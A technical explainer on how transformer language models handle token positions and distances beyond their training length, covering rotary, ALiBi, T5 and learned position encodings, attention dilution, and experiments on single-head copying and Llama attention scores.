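# How large language models handle token positions they were not trained on

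## Positions, distances and how a transformer represents them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on inputs up to a maximum number of tokens, called the training length. Users often give it longer inputs, which contain token positions and distances between tokens that it rarely or never encountered in training. Some models keep working far beyond the training length, while others fail within a few dozen tokens of exceeding it. Much of the difference comes from how the network represents a token's position.

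### Attention and order

Most of these models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Information passes between tokens only through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors per token: a query (what to look for), a key (what other tokens can match against) and a value (what to pass on). For the token at position $i$ the head then outputs

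$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(s_{il})},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score of key $j$ for query $i$, and $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query. The middle expression, the softmax, turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. Because it uses exponentials, a token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. The condition $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

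The score depends on the vectors at $i$ and $j$ but not on the positions themselves. Without the mask, shuffling the input shuffles the outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged, so "man" gets the same output vector in "man bites dog" as in "dog bites man". The causal mask only partly breaks this symmetry. In a single layer, swapping earlier tokens leaves the last token's output unchanged, because the sum runs over the same set. From the second layer on, the output can change, because the earlier tokens' vectors already depend on what came before each of them.

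### The main encodings

Designers usually add explicit position information. Before the first layer, the original transformers add a vector for each token's position index, which is its place counted from the start. With learned absolute encodings, training produces a table with one vector per index. The table ends at the training length, so it has no vector for any later index.

Vaswani and colleagues preferred a fixed sinusoidal encoding, which fills the vector with sines and cosines of the index, at wavelengths from about 6 to about 63,000 tokens. They thought it might let a model extrapolate to longer inputs, because the formula gives a vector for any index. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) found little extrapolation in such a model trained on 512-token stretches of Wikipedia. Its predictions improved with up to 20 extra tokens, held steady up to 50 and then got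 worse.

Other encodings adjust the attention score according to distance, the number of tokens from the current one back to the attended one. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes T5, a model in which each head adds one of 32 learned numbers to the score. Each number covers a range of distances. The ranges widen as distance grows, and all distances beyond 128 tokens share the last number. A single T5 layer therefore cannot distinguish a distance of 200 from one of 20,000, though deeper layers can represent longer distances by combining local information.

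Press and colleagues' own method, ALiBi, has no learned position parameters. It subtracts $m$ times the distance between two tokens from their attention score. The slope $m$ is fixed for each head and ranges from 1/2 to 1/256 in a model with eight heads.

Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to position. Su, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *RoFormer* (2021), and it has become the dominant choice in large models. When Press and colleagues put RoPE into their Wikipedia model, predictions improved as inputs grew to 200 tokens past the training length. With T5 buckets, they improved up to 600 tokens past it. With ALiBi, predictions were best at around twice the training length and remained strong at 10,000 tokens.

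The remaining option is to use no explicit position encoding, which researchers call NoPE. The transformer can still infer token order through the causal mask. *AdaRoPE* (2026) points out that NoPE is a limiting case of RoPE, with every rotation speed set to zero, and that setting only some speeds to zero gives partial rotation.

All of these methods except the learned table give a well-defined score at any length. However, the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) concludes that being able to compute positions beyond the training length does not make a model reliable there.

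### The rotary score, pair by pair

RoPE splits the $d$ coordinates of a query or key into $d/2$ rotary pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $p$ it turns the arrow of pair $f$ through the angle $p\,\omega_f$. The frequency $\omega_f=b^{-2f/d}$ shrinks from each pair to the next, and the base $b$ is a constant that the designers choose. Query and key both turn, so only the difference between their positions survives in the angle between them. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of that angle, and the score at distance $\Delta$ is therefore

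$$s(\Delta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{f=0}^{d/2-1}\lVert q_f\rVert\,\lVert k_f\rVert\,\cos(\omega_f\Delta+\varphi_f).$$

The two tokens' vectors before rotation fix the lengths and the starting angles $\varphi_f$. Distance does nothing except turn the arrows.

Distance alone is a good predictor of attention scores in many heads. *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on saving memory during long reasoning, replaced the queries and keys of each head with their averages, so that the formula gave one fixed curve over distance. Across the heads of three model families, these curves correlated with the actual scores at above 0.5 on average. This correlation does not establish a causal link, although the paper takes it to confirm one.

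RoPE does not necessarily weaken the link between tokens as they get farther apart, although Su and colleagues listed this as one of its advantages. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose attention weight is highest at exactly that distance. With random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance. So nothing in the formula keeps scores low for tokens beyond the training length.

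Barbero and colleagues also examined which pairs Gemma 7B, an open Google model, uses. A few heads rely on the fastest-rotating pairs to pick tokens by position alone, such as always the previous token. In other heads, the slowest-rotating pairs have the largest norms. The researchers suspect that these pairs carry content, but the norms don't prove it, because they only limit how much a pair can contribute to the score.

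*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Yuyang Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives an example with 128 rotary dimensions (64 pairs), a base of 500,000 (the value in Llama 3) and 32,768 tokens. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes about 5,215 turns, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn. The values for the pairs in between follow from the frequency formula, and the last column shows the effect of doubling the input length.

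| Rotary pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns in 32,768 tokens | Turns in 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 5,215 | 10,430 |
| 41 | 28,100 | 1.17 | 2.33 |
| 42 | 34,500 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| 48 | 118,000 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 63 (slowest) | 2,560,000 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

If the training length is 32,768 tokens, pairs 0 to 41 complete at least one full rotation within that length, so greater distances return them to angles already covered in training. The other 22 pairs do not complete a rotation, so they reach new angles as soon as the input exceeds the training length.

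When the length doubles beyond training, the pairs in the middle change the score most. With a starting angle of zero, the cosine of pair 63 falls from 0.997 at the end of the training length to 0.987 at double the length, which matters only if the norms are large. The cosine of pair 48 never fell below −0.17 in training but reaches −1 within double the length.

*Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) calls the boundary between the two groups the critical dimension and attributes extrapolation failures to the pairs beyond it. For Llama 2, only the first 92 of 128 dimensions covered a full period in training.

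The fast pairs can also produce unfamiliar angles. Their periods are not whole numbers of tokens, so new distances give angles that fall between the trained ones. *Resonance RoPE* (Wang, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2024) rounds the periods to whole numbers so that each fast pair repeats its trained angles. Even with this rounding, the fast pairs of Llama 2 together repeat a combination of angles only after more than 7 × 10^51 tokens. Every new distance therefore gives a new combination, and the practical question is whether the individual angles in it are familiar.

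### Four meanings of "unseen position"

Han and Ji call a model's ability to handle positions outside its training "position generalisation". But a position can be unfamiliar in four ways, and a longer input usually involves all four.

The index itself may be untrained, as when a token is at position 40,000 in a model trained on positions up to 32,768. A model with a learned position table fails in this case because it has no trained entry for that index. With RoPE, the index itself doesn't affect the attention scores, so adding a million to every index would leave them unchanged apart from rounding errors.

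The distance between two tokens may never have occurred in training, as when the token at position 40,000 attends to the token at position 1. This is the case in which slow rotary pairs reach new angles.

Large distances are rare in training, even when they fall within the training length. In a training text of 32,768 tokens, a distance of 1 occurs 32,767 times, a distance of 30,000 occurs 2,768 times and the greatest distance occurs once. Texts of 30,000 tokens or fewer contain no distances that large. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give this rarity as a reason to let large distances share a parameter, as T5 does. A model's stated training length therefore overstates the range of distances on which it has had much training.

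Finally, even when the relevant token is at a familiar distance, a longer input can reduce its attention weight by adding tokens that compete with it in the softmax, an effect called attention dilution. Suppose the relevant token scores 10 points above all the others, which tie. It gets 84% of the weight among 4,096 tokens, 40% among 32,768 and 25% among 65,536. *Jet-Long* (2026), a paper on extending rotary models to longer inputs, treats dilution and unfamiliar angles as separate failures with separate remedies: rescaling positions or frequencies for unfamiliar angles, and sharpening the softmax or penalizing some of the competing tokens for dilution.

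### Probes, ablations, interventions

A drop in accuracy on long inputs does not show which of these caused it, so researchers look inside the model. They train a small model, called a position probe, to read a token's position from the large model's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in readable form, though the large model may not use it. Failure is harder to interpret. If a probe fitted on short inputs gives wrong positions on long ones, the state may no longer encode position, or it may still encode position in a range the probe was not fitted on.

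An ablation removes a component, for instance by setting one head's output to zero, and measures what gets worse. A large drop in performance is evidence that the behaviour depends on that component, but this evidence can be misleading if the removal gives later layers inputs unlike any in training. The component may also matter when the drop is small, since another head may perform the same function.

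An intervention sets one internal quantity to a chosen value and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, one can rotate a key as if it were 500 tokens back instead of 50,000, without changing the text. If the model then retrieves a fact it had missed, the angle was a cause of the failure. This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, provided that the intervention changes only the intended quantity, but often it changes others too. Position interpolation divides all positions by a factor so that a longer input fits the trained range, but this also shrinks the angle between neighbouring tokens by the same factor. A change in accuracy therefore cannot be attributed to either effect alone.

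### Perplexity and retrieval

Researchers have traditionally used perplexity to measure whether a model still works under any of these methods. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better. Press and colleagues used it to compare encodings.

Perplexity can hardly change even when a model fails to use distant text, because it averages over every token and most tokens are predictable from the few sentences before them. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 on a text of 10,000 tokens, and only ten of those tokens depend on a fact stated far back. If the model loses access to the fact and its probability for each of those ten tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.001, perplexity rises only to about 10.07. Xiao and Zhu say more generally that perplexity tends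 to reflect the use of local context.

In an ALiBi model with eight heads, even the head with the weakest distance penalty lowers the score of a token 10,000 places back by 39. That leaves the token with almost no attention weight unless its content match is extraordinarily strong. Intermediate tokens may relay some of its information through several layers. Still, one would expect a flat perplexity curve at 10,000 tokens from a model that uses mainly the recent text.

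Rising perplexity is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues observe that in many tests later tokens are harder to predict because they depend on more of the earlier ones, so a failure may come from the harder task rather than the new position. In their synthetic benchmark, PosGen, every token depends on the same number of earlier tokens, so only position changes.

Researchers often test retrieval with RULER, a set of synthetic long-input tests. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) uses three of its tasks: finding a single planted fact, finding the right one among several with different keys, and following a chain of variable assignments. These tasks require the model to fetch something from a known place, and local fluency does not help. Xiao and Zhu caution that a model can pick out the right passage without understanding the whole input, and that the prompt's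 wording can change results considerably.

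## A single attention head that copies a token from a fixed distance

The difference between position encodings appears even in a model with one attention head trained on one task. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained such a head to copy the token K places before the last one. They studied which rule the head learns in training, since many rules fit short inputs but fail on long ones. Earlier theory mostly addressed whether a transformer can represent a rule that works at every length.

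Each input is a string of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20, so the head has to find its target by position. The model has one layer, represents each token as a vector with 64 coordinates, and lacks the feed-forward network (MLP) that normally processes each vector after attention. Training strings have 8 to 16 tokens, and test strings have up to 48. One version uses RoPE, and the other a learned absolute encoding.

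At K=1, RoPE's average accuracy over eight runs fell from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48. The learned absolute encoding also scored 1.00 within the training length, but only about 0.07 beyond it. Guessing would score 0.05.

### A score that depends only on distance

Let $q$ and $k$ be a query and a key before rotation, and let $R_p$ be the rotation RoPE applies at position $p$. Undoing a turn of $i$ steps and then making a turn of $j$ steps amounts to a turn of $j-i$ steps, so

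$$(R_i q)\cdot(R_j k)=q^\top R_i^\top R_j\,k=q^\top R_{j-i}\,k.$$

For any weights, the attention score depends on the two positions only through their difference. If the head scores a pair of tokens higher at distance 3 than at distance 5 in a sequence of length 16, it does so by the same margin at length 48.

A string of 48 tokens also contains distances from 16 to 47, which never occurred in training, and the proof does not rule out that one of them scores higher than the target. In the experiments, however, mean attention peaked at exactly K in every run and at every length, which has to be explained by what the head learned.

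### The carrier

Because the tokens are random, the head must attend most strongly to distance K regardless of which tokens appear. Singh and colleagues found that training produces this behavior by giving all keys a large common component, which they call the carrier. Queries also have a large common component, rotated in advance by the angles that correspond to K steps. When a key is K places back, RoPE's rotation cancels this initial rotation and the two components line up.

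In symbols, let the average key be $\rho u$, where $u$ has length one, and let the average query be $\rho R_{-K}u$. The average score at distance $\Delta$ is then

$$\bar s(\Delta)=\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt d}\sum_f p_f\cos\big(\omega_f(\Delta-K)\big),$$

where $p_f$ is the share of $u$'s squared length that lies in rotary pair $f$. At $\Delta=K$ every cosine equals one, so no distance can score higher, including distances that never occurred in training. Another distance could tie only if every pair in use had completed a whole number of turns, which does not happen in the tested range.

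The carrier fraction measures how much the keys have in common. It is the squared length of the average key divided by the average squared length of the keys. If the keys shared no direction, it would be about 0.016. The table gives the measured fractions and the cosine between the average query and the average key before and after rotating the key by K steps.

| K | Carrier fraction, keys | Carrier fraction, queries | Cosine, unrotated | Cosine, rotated by K |
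|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | −0.40 | 0.87 |

For K=2 and K=3, the averages align only after the rotation, as the account requires. For K=1, the average score instead peaks at distance 0, the last token itself. The head avoids copying that token because the query and key of the same token are correlated, and training uses this correlation to lower the score between them. The previous token then has the highest score. Singh and colleagues therefore claim the carrier mechanism only for K of 2 or more.

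They also prove that the average score reaches its highest possible value at distance K only if every active rotary pair aligns at that distance, and conclude that the carrier is "forced". That seems too strong, because a head can copy correctly as long as it scores K above the other distances it encounters. The measured cosines of 0.83 and 0.87 also fall short of perfect alignment. The proof shows that only the carrier guarantees the result at every length, but it doesn't rule out other arrangements that happen to work up to length 48.

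The carrier appears early in training. In one logged run of 4,000 steps, the key fraction rose from 0.04 to 0.74 within 200 steps and then levelled off near 0.80. It is an open question why gradient descent produces the carrier.

### Dilution

The peak stays at distance K, but attention dilution lowers it as the string grows. Treating the average scores as if they were the actual ones, the weight on the target in a string of length $L$ is

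$$a(L)=\frac{e^{\bar s(K)}}{\sum_{\Delta=0}^{L-1}e^{\bar s(\Delta)}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{\Delta\neq K}e^{\bar s(\Delta)-\bar s(K)}}=\frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,\bar r_L}.$$

The second step divides the numerator and denominator by $e^{\bar s(K)}$. $\bar r_L$ is the weight of the average competitor relative to the target. Every extra token adds a positive term to the denominator, which lowers the target's weight. If distant tokens all score about equally low, $\bar r_L$ hardly changes with length, and $1/a(L)$ grows linearly.

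For K=3, Singh and colleagues fitted the line $1.00+0.0096(L-1)$, where the average competitor gets about 1% of the target's weight. The target's weight is the reciprocal of this line, which is 0.87 at length 16 and 0.69 at length 48. The peak is still exactly three places back at length 48, but it is a fifth lower than at length 16. If the same line held at greater lengths, the target's weight would drop to one half at about 105 tokens, and contexts in larger models contain far more competitors than that.

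The straight line is an approximation. It explains 91 to 94% of the variance across the three values of K, but in one run at K=2 the peak weight stayed at 0.82 to 0.83 up to length 24, then fell to 0.76 at length 32 and 0.69 at length 48. Accuracy at K=2 was still 1.00 at length 48, even though the peak weight had fallen, because the rest of the weight was spread over many tokens and no single wrong answer received enough of it. At K=1, where competing tokens gain weight more than twice as fast as at K=3, accuracy fell.

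The rate depends on how sharply the head can separate neighbouring distances, and more rotary pairs make a sharper peak. Doubling the width from 64 to 128 coordinates cut the fitted slope from 0.0070 to 0.0004 at K=2. Splitting 64 coordinates among four heads had the opposite effect and lowered the peak at length 48 from 0.69 to 0.30.

### Position vectors that training never reaches

The learned absolute encoding fails for a simpler reason. Training strings have at most 16 tokens, so they use only the table's vectors for indices 0 to 15. The vector for index 30 never affects a training prediction, so its gradient is zero at every step. It keeps its random starting value unless the optimiser applies weight decay, which steadily shrinks all parameters towards zero. Either way, it contains no information about the task.

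Once the test string is longer than 16 + K tokens, both the last token and its target have such vectors. The head then attends most to some fixed index inside the trained range. At K=2 with strong weight decay, this index averaged 12.7, close to 13, the target's index in the longest training strings. Without weight decay, it averaged 7.3 and varied more between runs. Accuracy was 0.08 to 0.10 in all cases.

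Singh and colleagues tried three repairs after training: stretching the trained table over the longer input, reusing the last trained vector for all later positions, and rescaling the indices. Accuracy stayed at 0.05 to 0.06. Stretching and rescaling change the index difference between neighbours, which the copying rule relies on, while reusing one vector makes the new positions indistinguishable.

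Absolute encodings do better when the target is at a fixed index rather than a fixed distance. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) trained one-head models on strings of up to 20 tokens. When the target was the previous token, RoPE scored 0.87 at length 60, while learned absolute vectors scored 0.08, which is chance for a 12-token vocabulary. When the target was the first token of the string, the absolute model scored 1.00 at length 60, while RoPE scored 0.13 at length 30. The first token's index was seen in training, but its distance from the current token grows as the string gets longer. An encoding therefore helps a model handle longer inputs only if the property it holds constant, index or distance, is also constant in the task.

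### Other encodings, linear attention and a second layer

ALiBi and T5-style biases also depend only on distance, and Singh and colleagues tested both in the same head. ALiBi reached about 0.97 at K=1 but only 0.11 to 0.13 at K=2, where it kept selecting the previous token because its distance penalty is always smallest for the nearest token. The T5-style bias could select any K, but its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 because all far tokens share one bias, so the head can't distinguish them by position.

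The ALiBi result at K=1 is fragile. Han and colleagues prove that a one-head ALiBi model cannot pick out the previous token by position, since a score that changes linearly with distance is highest at one end of the string. Their trained one-head model scored 0.18 at length 60, while a model with two layers and four heads scored 1.00. Singh's head presumably succeeded by using content to suppress its own token, as described above. Han's head may have had too weak a penalty to do the same, because the standard ALiBi formula gives a single head a slope of only 1/256.

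A head whose scores depend only on distance can still fail at longer lengths, as a control experiment without the softmax shows. Singh and colleagues kept RoPE but used the raw scores, divided by the length, as attention weights. At K=2, this linear attention scored 0.96 at length 16 but 0.07 at length 48, where the softmax version scored 1.00. The linear version's key carrier fraction was only 0.07. Training used 32 rotary pairs to fit the scores at just 16 distances, so the scores at other distances could take almost any value.

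The paper concludes that the carrier is specific to softmax attention, but extrapolation in general does not need softmax. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a different, one-layer linear model, learned relative vectors generalise to longer inputs while absolute ones fail. In its addition experiments, a transformer with relative vectors trained on numbers of up to five digits handled much longer ones, while one with absolute vectors failed at six digits.

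Singh's result also holds in a more ordinary transformer with two layers, four heads and MLPs, which had to output the token three places back at every position. With RoPE, accuracy stayed at 1.00 up to length 48. With the learned absolute encoding, it was 0.66, 0.51 and 0.37 at lengths 24, 32 and 48, close to the share of positions within the trained range. The RoPE head responsible for the shift had a key carrier fraction of 0.98, compared with a baseline of 0.02.

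Parts of a model outside attention can also depend on the position values seen in training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) analyses a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks how deeply brackets are nested. One head computes the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets, divided by the number of tokens so far. The first-layer MLP then has to multiply this average by the number of tokens to recover the depth, and it approximates the product with a series of learned steps. Accuracy on strings of 50 to 60 tokens was 99.99% with training lengths up to 62, but about 95% with training lengths up to 48. McCann attributes the drop to the steps being centred on trained position values, so that new positions fall between them, though no intervention tested this. The drop is small compared with that of Singh's absolute model, probably because this network computes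 its position inputs with fixed formulas that vary smoothly beyond the trained range, while Singh's model receives untrained vectors at new positions.

### Randomised positions in training

If absolute encodings fail because some vectors never receive a gradient, the remedy is to train those vectors without lengthening the text. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) had already done this in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*. For a training string of, say, 30 tokens, they drew 30 different indices at random from 1 to 2,048, sorted them and assigned them to the tokens in order. Over many training steps, this procedure uses every index.

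The models were trained on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested on strings of 41 to 500. Across 15 algorithmic tasks, the best randomised encoding was on average 12.0 percentage points more accurate than the best standard one. For learned vectors, the type that fails in Singh's experiment, randomisation raised accuracy from 25.9% to 99.5% on sorting, but only from 50.8% to 53.0% on duplicating a string, where guessing gives 50%.

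Every position vector must therefore receive a gradient, but the model must also learn to treat equal distances alike. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, shifted sentences to later positions in models such as GPT-2, whose position vectors had all been trained. More than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity in GPT-2 when they started at the usual first position.

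Random gaps may even make the copying task harder. With 30 indices spread over 2,048, the token three places back can be 20 index steps away in one string and 400 in the next, so only the order of tokens is reliable. Adding one random offset to all indices instead preserves distances. *SHAPE* (Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021) did this with sinusoidal encodings in a translation model trained on sentences of up to 50 tokens. On a test set that included longer sentences, the translation score rose from 29.22 to 29.80, about level with the 29.86 of a relative encoding. Singh and colleagues cite Ruoss's results in support of their account, but tested neither method on their own task.

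Randomised indices do not reduce dilution, and Ruoss and colleagues list flatter attention on longer inputs as a remaining problem. Their method also requires a maximum length chosen in advance. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) removed that limit in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* by drawing real-number indices from a fixed interval during training and spacing them evenly across it at test time. With this method, models of around 100 million parameters copied strings of twice the trained length with about 80% accuracy, but they still got worse as inputs grew.

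### How far the toy case reaches

A fixed distance is the easiest case for a relative encoding. Copying a whole string is harder because the model must look back by the string's length, which changes with the input. Han and colleagues prove that a single head cannot keep looking back by the right distance as strings get longer if its score depends only on distance and has one highest peak. Their RoPE model scored 0.10 on such a task at length 60. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three much larger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also often failed to reproduce repetitive strings that fit easily within their context windows. They attribute this partly to RoPE, which represents fixed distances more readily than ones that depend on length.

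The test strings are also too short to show a problem that RoPE has in large models. Singh's head has 32 rotary pairs with a base of 10,000. Over the 47 steps of the longest test string, the slowest pair turns by 0.006 radians and half of the pairs turn by less than half a radian. Those pairs add nearly the same amount to the score at every distance, so they have little effect on which token the head selects. The faster pairs do reach new angles, but with a carrier aligned at K, a new angle can only lower a competitor's score. In a large model reading far past its training length, the slow pairs also reach untrained angles. If a head uses those pairs to match content, the new angles could raise a competitor's score.

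## Llama attention scores as a sum of position and content

Singh's head had to select tokens by distance alone. The heads of a large language model also have to match content, and RoPE mixes the effects of position and content on the attention score. In principle, moving two keys 100 tokens further back could raise one key's score and lower the other's, because their rotary pairs start at different angles. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, found much less mixing in Llama models than the formula allows, with most of the variation in attention scores coming from the sum of a number for position and a number for content. They take this as the reason language models tolerate shuffled words and, with suitable extension methods, inputs far longer than the training length.

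### Fitting the score table

The scores of one head on one text form a table with a row for each query and a column for each key. Han and Ji noticed stripes in these tables along the rows, the columns and the diagonals. Scores in a row share a query, scores in a column share a key, and scores on a diagonal share a distance. They therefore approximated each score as

$$s_{ij}\approx a_{i-j}+b_i+c_j$$

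and chose the three lists of numbers by least squares. The sums correlated with the real scores at 0.865. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance explained, here about 75%.

Some of that variance comes from $b_i$, which cannot affect attention because adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The fit also uses one distance curve for all queries, although in RoPE each query has its own.

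Han and Ji avoided both problems by holding one query fixed and replacing the real distance with a fake one. They computed the score that every key would get at every distance $d$, changing only the rotation angle. In this new table, each row is a distance and each column a key, and they fitted

$$s_{dj}\approx a_d+b_j.$$

In the least-squares fit, $a_d$ is the average of row $d$ and $b_j$ is the average of column $j$, each minus half the overall average. This fit reached a correlation of 0.947, or 90% of the variance. A formula that computes both parts directly from the query and key vectors reached 0.959, or 92%. No sum of this form can beat the least-squares fit on the same table, so these two correlations must come from different sets of scores and are not directly comparable.

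The unexplained tenth of the variance can matter because softmax exponentiates the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3, the residuals of the two-part fit have a standard deviation of about 0.96, and a token whose score is two residual standard deviations above its fitted value gets almost seven times the weight that the fit implies. Correlation also counts all scores equally, while softmax gives most of the weight to the few highest, so a fit can be accurate for thousands of tokens that the head ignores but wrong for the one it should retrieve.

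It is also unclear which model produced these numbers. Han and Ji call it Llama-3.2-7B, but Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), lists only models with 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion parameters. Han and Ji show similar patterns for Llama 2, which has a 7B version. The model's identity matters because their explanation depends on the training length. Llama 2 7B has a context length of 4,096 tokens, while Meta gives 128K for the two smallest Llama 3.2 models.

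### Why a product can look like a sum

The explanation starts from a common component in the keys, much like the carrier in Singh's head. In one rotary pair, write a key as $m+\delta$, where $m$ is the average key and $\delta$ is this key's deviation from it. Let $R_\theta$ be the rotation by the angle $\theta$ that belongs to the distance, and let $I$ be the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. Before division by $\sqrt d$, the pair contributes

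$$q\cdot R_\theta(m+\delta)=\underbrace{q\cdot R_\theta m}_{\text{position}}+\underbrace{q\cdot\delta}_{\text{content}}+\underbrace{q\cdot(R_\theta-I)\,\delta}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The position part depends on the query and the distance, the content part depends on the query and the key, and only the interaction depends on all three. A rotation by $\theta$ moves a vector by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times its length, so the interaction is small if the pair rotates only a little.

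For example, suppose a query has length 1 and the average key has length 10 and points the opposite way. Individual keys deviate from the average by up to 1 in either direction along the same line, and the pair turns by 0.5 radians over the training length. The position part then rises by 1.22, from −10 to −8.78, while the content part spans a range of 2, from −1 to 1. The interaction is at most $1-\cos 0.5$, or about 0.12, in magnitude.

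Deviations in other directions interact more strongly, by up to 0.49 in this example. Han and Ji's proof does not account for this because it replaces the length of each key with the length of the average plus the length of the deviation, which is exact only when the average and the deviation point the same way.

The theorem requires a few slow pairs to have much larger norms than all the others, and the keys in those pairs to stay close to their average. Where the average key starts out nearly opposite the query, the pair must also turn very little within the training length. Under these conditions, the interaction becomes negligible in the limit compared with whichever of the position and content parts varies more. A limit gives no error bound for a particular model, so the evidence for Llama is the measured correlations. The theorem also allows an interaction as large as the content part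 to count as negligible if the position part varies much more.

### Do real heads meet the conditions?

Han and Ji plotted the average queries and keys of several heads and found a few slow pairs of this kind. Randomly initialised weights don't produce these pairs, so Han and Ji conclude that training does.

Other researchers have found the same common component. *TriAttention* measures it by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors, which gives 1 if all the vectors are identical. About 90% of the heads in Qwen3-8B exceeded 0.95, whether the text was maths, code or chat. For vectors of equal length, a ratio of 0.95 means the typical deviation is a third as long as the average vector. In the example above, the deviation was at most a tenth as long.

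It is less certain that the pairs turn little enough. In Llama 2, the slowest pair turns by 0.47 radians over 4,096 tokens, close to the example, but only the six slowest of the 64 pairs turn by less than one radian. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found that the largest query and key values mostly lie in pairs that complete at most one turn within the context length. This held for Phi-1, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which differ considerably in architecture. One such pair in Phi-1 turns by about 2 radians over the model's 2,048 tokens, an angle at which the interaction can be larger than the content part.

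To find out what this pair does in one head, Jonasson also computed the score curve from the average query and key, with and without the pair. Up to about 50 tokens, leaving it out only shifted the curve by a constant, which does not affect the softmax output. At longer distances, the faster pairs' contribution sometimes returned almost to its starting level, and without the slow pair the head would have attended to tokens at those distances. Jonasson did not test this by removing the pair from the running model.

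In the same head, the keys for the beginning-of-text marker and the first line break lay far from the average and received a large share of the attention. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks because they absorb attention when there is no useful information for a head to retrieve. The assumption of small deviations can therefore fail for the tokens with the most weight.

The theorem does not apply to heads that attend to tokens at a fixed, short distance. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for heads that give, on average, at least 10% of their weight to one distance, and found such heads for distances of 0 to 4 tokens. In each model, either the queries or the keys of these heads lay almost entirely along one direction, which accounted for more than 90% of their squared length on average.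 When the text consisted of random tokens, most of these heads still gave the same distance at least half its usual weight.

Fast and medium pairs produce the peak in these heads, and slow pairs contribute little, the reverse of what Han and Ji assume. The scores can still be close to a sum where the keys barely deviate from their average, because there is little content for distance to interact with. In Gemma and Llama 3, Cheng and colleagues traced the common direction in the first layer to the token vectors, which all have a similar component along one axis. In Qwen2.5, they traced it to large bias terms.

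### Shuffled words and shifted keys

If position only adds a number to the score, a small error in a token's position should change that number slightly and leave the content match intact. Han and Ji tested this by shuffling words in the input, shuffling keys inside every attention layer, and adding random offsets to the position indices of keys.

The first test measured perplexity on scientific articles, where the undisturbed model scored 3.688. Shuffling 1% of the tokens over distances of up to 1,000 raised perplexity by 0.02, and offsetting the position indices of 1% of the tokens by up to 10 raised it by 0.01.

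The average may again understate the effect on the few tokens that moved. If the whole increase of 0.02 came from predicting those tokens, which make up 1% of the total, the probability the model gave each of them would have fallen by a factor of about 1.7. Some of the increase will have come from neighbouring tokens instead.

Han and Ji also tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. The model scored 42.53 without any disturbance. The table shows its scores when the disturbance moved tokens, keys or indices by at most five places.

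| Share disturbed | Words shuffled | Keys shuffled | Indices offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42.53 | 42.56 | 42.64 |
| 1% | 42.37 | 42.33 | 42.74 |
| 5% | 42.34 | 41.98 | 42.42 |
| 10% | 41.44 | 41.15 | 42.44 |
| 50% | 37.39 | 35.11 | 37.19 |

Some disturbed runs scored slightly higher than the undisturbed one, so differences of about 0.2 points are probably noise. Offsetting 10% of the indices had no clear effect. Shuffling 10% of the keys lowered the score by 1.38 points, although Han and Ji say in their text that the loss was less than 0.1%. Disturbing half of the tokens lowered the score by between 5 and 7 points.

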